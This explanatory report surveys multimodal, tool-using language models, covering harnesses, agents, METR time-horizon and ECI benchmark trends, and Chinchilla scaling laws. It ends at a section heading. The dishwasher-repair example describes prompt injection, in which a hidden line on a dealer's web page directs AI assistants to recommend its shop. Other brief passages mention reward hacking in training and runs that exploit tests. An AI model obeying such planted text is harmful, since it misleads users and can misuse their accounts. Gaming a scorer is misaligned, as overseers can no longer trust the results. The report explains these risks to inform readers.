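# The likely course of multimodal and tool-using large language models over the next few years

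## What multimodal, tool-using language models are

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, sound or video. A tool-using model can also send requests to outside software, for example to search the web or run a program, and continue from the result. Most chat assistants and coding tools from the large AI companies now use models that do both.

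Multimodal models differ in which media they accept and which they produce. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model of the US company Anthropic, accepts text and images but returns only text, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 models also accept sound and video, but the most capable of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, generates neither images nor sound, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists separate models for these and other media, with Nano Banana for images, Gemini Audio for speech, Veo for video and Lyria for music. An assistant that appears to be one model that can see, talk and draw may therefore be several, and a weakness in one need not exist in the others.

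### Tokens, training and computation

A model works in tokens. A token of text is a short word or a fragment of a longer one; in other modalities it can be a patch of an image or a slice of sound. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. A one-page answer takes several hundred such rounds. Formally, a model with parameters θ gives a sequence x₁, …, xₙ the probability

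p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor depends on θ. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts θ to make this probability as high as possible on a very large body of text and other data. Nobody programs in facts or grammar. They end up in the parameters because they help prediction: a network that has captured Ohm's law puts more probability on the right last line of a worked physics exercise than a network that has not.

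A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may produce five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning and agents, describe a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The training program samples a group of answers to one problem, scores each of them and compares each score with the rest of the group. If two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the update makes the tokens of those two more probable and the tokens of the other six less probable. The method does not need a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. It still needs a scorer, and training reinforces whatever the scorer rewards, including tricks its designers did not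 mean to reward.

Pretraining and RL are separate stages of training, and a model can spend some time between them. On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, from his company xAI, had completed pretraining, was undergoing RL and was "not yet incredible", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Developers pay for training once per model, but every request adds the cost of inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. Since late 2024, using more inference compute has been a second way to improve results. The model generates a long stretch of working before the visible answer, and the user can set roughly how long. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without the setting and the cost per task. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, taking about 44 minutes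 and costing $26.54 per task. The index is a composite of nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge that Artificial Analysis (2026) overhauled in October. At the lower "xhigh" setting, Fable 5.2 scores 62, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also scores 62 at its own maximum setting, for $4.00 per task, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

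### Model, harness and agent

A model on its own does nothing between calls and keeps no memory of them; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a stateless text-completion engine. To work through a task, it needs a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions and calls the model in a loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". For example, Claude Code is a harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to Anthropic's documentation as cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

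The vocabulary is still new. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the literature has no single definition of a harness, and that some authors reserve the word "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before a run, such as instructions and tool descriptions. This distinction matters little, because the harness keeps rebuilding those parts during the run. Under the definitions in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), even a chatbot that answers once and calls no tools counts as an agent, as the limiting case.

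In the simplest loop the harness passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action that the model's output requests, adds the result to the context (the material the model reads on its next call) and calls the model again. The request takes the form of a tool call, a structured piece of text with the name of a tool and its inputs. The model itself never touches the web or the disk. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. Liu and colleagues write one turn of the loop as a product of two probabilities:

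π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z).

Here h is the history so far, z is a stretch of reasoning, and a is an action, which may be a tool call or the final answer. The model produces reasoning given the history, then an action given both. Extra inference compute can either lengthen z or allow more turns. Each turn brings back an observation that reasoning alone could not supply, such as what is on page 34 of a manual that was not in the training data.

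Results that the ARC Prize Foundation published for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Mowshowitz reproduces, show how much the harness matters. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 70.3% in the foundation's standard harness and 100.0% in one fitted to the provider's own interface. The run in the fitted harness also cost less, about $4,100 against $24,200. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol went from 54.9% to 98.2%. Sol gained more, but Astra had reached the maximum score, so the results don't establish whether weaker models benefit more from a good harness. They do suggest that on some tasks a change in the surrounding software improves scores as much as a new generation of model does.

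### One repair request from start to finish

Suppose a dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle, with cold water inside and an error code on its display. Its owner photographs the display and the rating plate inside the door, then asks her phone aloud what is wrong and whether she can fix it herself.

The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the photograph and the question into the context. A network called an encoder converts the photograph's pixels into a form the model can process alongside text. The spoken question goes through a similar conversion, or a separate model transcribes it. The model then has to identify the error code and the machine's model number correctly. A plate photographed at an angle in poor light can be hard to read. If one character of the model number is wrong, the search brings up the manual for another machine,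 which can lead to the wrong repair even if every later step is correct.

Next the model generates a search call with the product's model number and the word "manual". The harness runs the search and returns the results as text, and the model makes another call to open the manufacturer's document. These pages enter the same context as the owner's question, and the model cannot reliably separate the two. If a dishonest parts dealer has hidden a line on its site that instructs AI assistants to recommend its shop, the model may follow it as if it came from the owner. This is called prompt injection, and images and recordings can carry it as well as web pages. In this case the harm is a bad purchase, but an agent that also had access to the owner's email account and payment card could do much more harm by following the same kind of hidden instruction.

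Suppose the manual gives the code as a heating fault and rates the heating element at 1,800 watts on a 230-volt supply. A sound element should then have a resistance of about

R = V² / P = 230² / 1,800 ≈ 29.4 ohms.

A current model would probably get this right token by token, without a tool. It can also write a line of code and have the harness run it, which takes little computation and leaves a result that someone can check. Its answer is then to unplug the machine, take off the panel, and measure the resistance across the element's terminals with a meter. A reading near 29 ohms points to a fault elsewhere, and no continuity means the element is broken.

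The owner wants to hear the answer because her hands are busy. Gemini 4 Carbon could have done the search and run the code, but it has no audio output, so a product built on it must pass the finished text to a speech model. A model that handles sound directly could produce the speech itself, and might also be able to interpret the noise of the pump. But someone listening to a spoken answer cannot glance back at a figure or follow a link to its source. The technology that generates the assistant's voice can also copy a particular person's voice.

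If the element is broken, the agent could order a new one by operating the shop's website through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which the field calls computer use. The owner would still have to fit the part. Some robots do run on multimodal models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 at sorting parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines, which are much more orderly than the space under a kitchen counter.

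A technician might need half an hour for the diagnosis. A model's time horizon, one of the main measures of progress, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. How fast it grows depends on how much computation developers can put into the next models and, increasingly, on how much of the research earlier models can do.

### From chatbots to agents

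When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only read and write text and had no access to anything newer than its training data. ChatGPT's users gained image input in 2023 with GPT-4. In 2024 GPT-4o took in and produced speech directly, whereas earlier voice products had chained a transcriber, a text model and a synthetic voice. Late that year OpenAI introduced o1, the first of its reasoning models, which were trained with RL to work at length before answering. Coding and tool use improved over the same months, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) dates the start of the agentic era, for many developers, to the company's own Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. During 2025 companies sold agents as products, first for programming and then for browsing and office work. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable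 and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. This was a company demonstration, not a controlled test, but nothing like it was available two years earlier.

### The leading systems in early December 2026

Three US companies released new flagship models within ten days in November. The scores below are from version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, with each model at its highest setting. Mynavi News reports all of them except the score for Gemini 4 Neon, which is Google's own figure. TecAdmin reports that score and the prices.

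| System | Developer | Release (2026) | Index score | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 65 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 61 | $3 / $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 60 | $4 / $20 (since 1 December) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | 57 | $2 / $10 |

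Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. A model may therefore be able to do more than its public version allows, which matters when inferring risk from a public product.

The order of the table is not robust. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beats Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. However, OpenAI chose the tests, and the comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model. The two models are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Users have been less enthusiastic about Astra than these numbers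 would suggest. Mowshowitz found feedback mostly negative, with complaints that Astra solves very hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted. The media company Every, which has a team of thirty, wrote that nobody there who tried Astra had switched back to it.

Outside these three companies, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November at $1.50 and $4.50 per million tokens, and Meta has Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive agent work. All the models in the table are available only on their makers' terms. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, up from 3. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led that group with 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap may have widened partly because the new version of the index relies more on private test questions that no developer can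 have trained on. Nvidia has announced an open family, Nemotron 4, and plans the first release for early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

### The period and the questions

"The next few years" means from now to about the end of 2029. Three years is a long time in this field. Three years ago, at the end of 2023, image input was a novelty and nobody sold a reasoning model.

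One question about this period is whether capability will keep growing, and how fast. It has grown quickly so far, but that growth will last only as long as its causes do, and the computation behind it costs more each year. A second question is what tools add. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that much of what people credit to models comes from the software around them, which can improve between one model and the next. That software also lets a model's mistakes have effects beyond the text it produces. The third question is how images and sound change the risks, which differ for inputs and outputs. A photograph or recording can mislead a model or carry hidden instructions, while a generated face or voice can deceive someone who never used the model.

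## How fast measured capability has grown

Two measures dominate the argument over how fast AI is improving: the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates mostly from software tasks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many tests on one scale. Both have risen quickly since late 2024, and neither had visibly slowed by November 2026. But the tasks they use are much tidier than most paid work, and success rates from inside OpenAI and Google are far lower.

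### How METR estimates a time horizon

For most tasks, METR first times professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that scored points by exploiting the test.

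METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, p has to be 0.8, which happens when the whole expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39. This gives

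h₈₀ = h / e^(1.39/β).

If success falls gradually as tasks get longer, β is small and the 80% horizon is many times shorter than the 50% one. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The ratio of 5.5 implies a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5's 90% horizon would be about nine minutes, meaning it would fail one in ten tasks that take a person that long, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result.

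The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for LLMs, makes a similar complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. His objection holds for the level of capability but is weaker for the trend, because METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar rate from a lower base.

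A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks the model handles reliably can therefore get more out of it than the average suggests. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

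### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI doesn't need human timings. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and fits a curve of the same family as METR's. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The fit finds all these numbers together. No single benchmark has to cover the whole range, because an easy test that GPT-4 and o1 both took can link their scores, and a harder one can link o1 with its successors. As a result the scale can extend past the point where older tests are full.

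The ECI unit is arbitrary, so a gain of ten points doesn't directly measure how much more work a model can do. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports that among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

### The pace since 2023

The table below gives METR's series for the 50% horizon. The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. METR estimated the Astra value with a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

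| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, describes the same change as a rise in annual growth from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold afterwards. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026.

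The ECI has grown more evenly. The next table compares its pace with METR's, using Naam's rule to convert points into doublings. The ECI figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2019 to early 2025 | about 3× a year | 7 months |
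| METR | since 2024 | about 10× a year | 3.6 months |
| METR, new tasks | to November 2026 | about 10× a year | 3.6 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI | since late 2024 | 14 points a year | 4.3 months |
| ECI, OpenAI's in-house version | since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year | 3.7 months |

The agreement in the last column is partly built in, because Naam's rule comes from models that appear in both series. But the ECI also covers subjects other than software, and its steady growth makes it unlikely that METR's numbers rose only because of the tasks METR chose.

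Measurements of public models may also lag behind actual capability, because companies use stronger models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR put that acceleration at roughly a factor of two, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, but this estimate does not measure how much of it AI caused.

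Part of the earlier growth may come from measuring task difficulty in human time. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and that outside this range it rises roughly as METR assumed. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost all of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the two-to-30-minute range, unlike the rise from o1 to Opus 4.6, so Fithian's correction makes the recent growth look more substantial relative to the earlier growth.

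### A test suite that ran out of hard tasks

The latest values in METR's series matter most for the next few years, but they are also the least certain. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, even the longest ones, there is little data to determine the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%, and many estimates fit almost equally well.

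To try to get ahead of this problem, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated.

Opus 4.6, released that month, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two reasons for the width besides saturation: the suite has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to guess how long those would take a person. Lee quotes David Rein, Cotra's colleague at METR, as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer, and METR now labels every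 measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

These intervals leave little doubt that models improved a great deal between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. They don't show whether Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.6 on these tasks or several times better, so a claim that progress sped up in the spring of 2026 needs other evidence.

### Extending the trend to December 2028

From February 2026 to December 2028 is 34 months. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches

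12 × 2^(34/4) ≈ 4,300 hours,

or about two working years. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, it reaches

12 × 2^(34/7) ≈ 350 hours,

or about two working months. The two results differ by a factor of 12, and so do the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6. Starting from 5.3 hours with the fast doubling gives about 1,900 hours, and so does starting from 66 hours with the slow one. The uncertainty about where models stood in February 2026 is thus as large as the effect of nearly halving the doubling time.

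Events since February favour the faster rate. For September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the slow trend gives 24 hours and the fast trend gives 40. METR reportedly found a work week, which matches the fast trend. This is one estimate from a different set of tasks, but it is more than double what the long-run trend implied for the end of the year, which Cotra calculated in January as somewhat less than 20 hours.

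The meaning of a 4,300-hour horizon is less clear. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. A real task of two working years, such as designing and building a new database system, usually involves other people and changes of plan. Nobody has a benchmark with tasks like this, and paying contractors to do them for comparison would take two years. The extrapolation is useful for showing how quickly the trend would pass anything METR has measured. Using it to predict that a model will do the work of a two-year project assumes that length is the only thing that makes such a project hard.

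### Whether the curve has already bent

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, look alike. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. In their fit, the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, falls on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid also fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

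That comparison favours the sigmoid more than it should. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 50% counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so an error of two minutes counts the same for both models, although it would be enormous for GPT-2. The last few models dominate such a fit, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter to fit them.

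Later models provide a better test, and their results contradict the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection. The leading models released around the inflection in June 2025 were o3 (April, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes), Grok 4 (July, 1 hour 50 minutes) and GPT-5 (August, 2 hours 17 minutes), so the ceiling should be between three and four and a half hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the date on the preprint. The lower ends of the intervals for Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) and Mythos Preview (8.5 hours) are both above that ceiling. METR switched to its enlarged suite between the earlier measurements and these, but its new estimates for older models mostly stayed within the old intervals, so the switch can't explain a gap of this size.

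Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a horizon is a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

Here b stands for the base model that comes out of pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, r for the reasoning that developers have trained into models since o1, and γ₁ and γ₂ for constants. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. As the base model levels off, reasoning drives further growth, so the product keeps rising in what looks like a single exponential. Once both have levelled off, growth stops unless somebody invents a new technique of similar importance. The fit places the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

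This version is harder to refute because it stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came too early to test the slowdown it predicts, but they suggest that its values are too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives just under seven hours in July 2026, and the interval for Mythos Preview was already entirely above that in the spring. GPT-6 Astra came out three months after the supposed inflection for reasoning, and its reported time horizon of a week shows no sign of a slowdown.

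None of this rules out a plateau in 2027 or 2028. METR says it didn't use a logistic curve because, before growth slows, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, the data can't show that no ceiling is near. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are. Their strongest point, which doesn't depend on the fit, is that reasoning training was a new source of improvement in late 2024. A trend that includes its arrival will continue only if reasoning training keeps producing gains or another source appears.

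### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research and development. The METR update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal reports that the time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

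The results on judgement were much weaker. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither task has an automatic check of the answer, and this probably matters more than their length. Developers can run RL on millions of programming problems because a program can test the solutions. They have no comparable test for whether an evaluation would teach researchers anything, and finding out from experience may take months. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised exaggerated claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

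Critics had long said that METR's original suite left this kind of work out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: software scores every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require managing a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Witkin also considers the sample of human testers too small and too biased, and concludes that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. METR concedes much of the criticism. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did. It also found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Witkin's conclusion would be right if progress on tidy tasks were not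 matched by progress in ordinary work, which can now be partly checked with data from inside AI companies.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often its coding agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, researchers gave the agents longer and more complex tasks as the year went on, but rarely asked them to do high-level planning. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that from March to October the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

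Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching runs and 25% of those for writing inference and serving code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The iXBT article gives a rate of 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

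Naam uses these data and a similar chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model to argue that the famous graphs are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. By contrast, METR's chart gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. For current models, Naam extrapolates from ECI scores and gets horizons 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Anthropic has not released comparable data.

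Both sets of numbers can be correct, because they measure time differently. METR's contractors come to a task without knowing the project, much like a new employee. An OpenAI researcher who estimates that a job would take 20 minutes already knows the code, the people and what has failed before. Naam accepts that this could account for up to a tenfold difference. That would leave a factor of three or four, which missing context, vague instructions and stricter standards could plausibly explain. METR's measure is better for comparing models over time, since every model gets the same tasks, but the in-house rates are closer to what an employer would see.

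Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. If it stayed at a factor of 33, horizons on real work would trail those on benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But if horizons on real work grow much more slowly, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to the economy at any date.

OpenAI's rates allow a rough check with METR's own method. If three and six hours are taken as the approximate midpoints of the two length bands, a logistic curve through the March figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. The October figures put it at about 2 hours 15 minutes, a doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its long-run one. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of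 the data. Still, the October value agrees with Naam's, and the pattern would explain why he and METR reach such different conclusions, since on real work agents now succeed much more often at long tasks, while the length of task they can do dependably has barely changed.

METR gives each model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. This complicates every version of the calculation. If the researchers began delegating harder problems of the same length, the rates understate how much the agents improved. If they learned to pick jobs that agents do well, such as monitoring, part of the rise from 23% to 46% comes from their better choices. Giving the March and October models the same sample of real tasks would separate the two effects.

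## Whether more computation can keep improving the models

More computation still improves models, whether developers use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, but each further gain takes several times as much computation as the one before. Steady progress therefore requires computation to grow exponentially. Chips, power, money and data can probably support that growth until about 2028. Growth is likely to be slower afterwards, although better algorithms may make up part of the difference.

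### What tenfold compute buys in pretraining

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a simple law to the loss after pretraining:

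L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict exactly what people will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

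The Chinchilla team's constants were wrong. They implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter model, on 20 per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch AI's replication, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart, and their new fit gave an optimum of about 20. One of the original paper's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times its training compute. Totals can differ in the last digit because of rounding.

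| Part of the loss | Original constants | Same, tenfold compute | Epoch's re-estimate | Same, tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A / N^a | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| B / D^b | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.854 | 1.974 | 1.921 |

With the re-estimated constants, ten times as much compute cuts each of the two reducible terms in the loss by about a third, but the total loss falls by less than 3%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Another tenfold increase would cut what remains of those two terms by about a third again.

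The broad Chinchilla result has held up better than its exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main conclusions hold under three different ways of counting the original models' parameters. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that when the Chinchilla law is used to predict the loss of large training runs from small ones, it does so poorly, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. The law is good evidence that more pretraining will keep lowering the loss, but weaker evidence of how much a run a thousand times larger would lower it.

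Developers also depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. According to the scaling law, quality falls only slightly. On Epoch's constants, a model half Chinchilla's size, trained with the same compute, would have a loss of 1.979 instead of 1.974, and each answer would take about half the computation. The drawback is that the smaller model would need twice as much training text.

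### From lower loss to benchmark scores

A 3% fall in loss can come with a large gain in skill or none, because loss is averaged over all tokens, including commas and predictable word endings, while success at a task may depend on only a few. Long tasks also magnify small differences. A model that gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% per step it does so in 90%. The score rises sharply if the better predictions fall on the steps that matter, which can't be determined from the loss.

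In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore related pretraining compute directly to test scores, without first predicting the loss. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, most of them with open weights, and estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, so that a few outliers would not set the limit. This boundary followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, a little under twice the compute used to train Chinchilla, the best-trained models should reach 83% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 70% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems. The estimates are 56% for MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, 54% for the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and 42% for the graduate-level science questions of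 GPQA.

For four of the six benchmarks, the boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted to one period had coverage in the next period within two percentage points of the intended level. Mathematics was the main exception. Their estimate for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, whereas on MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%. This makes sense if a small model can learn a method of reasoning but can't store a large number of facts. These results also mean that developers can now get much of the progress in reasoning without a larger base model, mainly through what they do after pretraining. But the data are observational, and a new training method could move any of these boundaries.

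### One step of reinforcement learning

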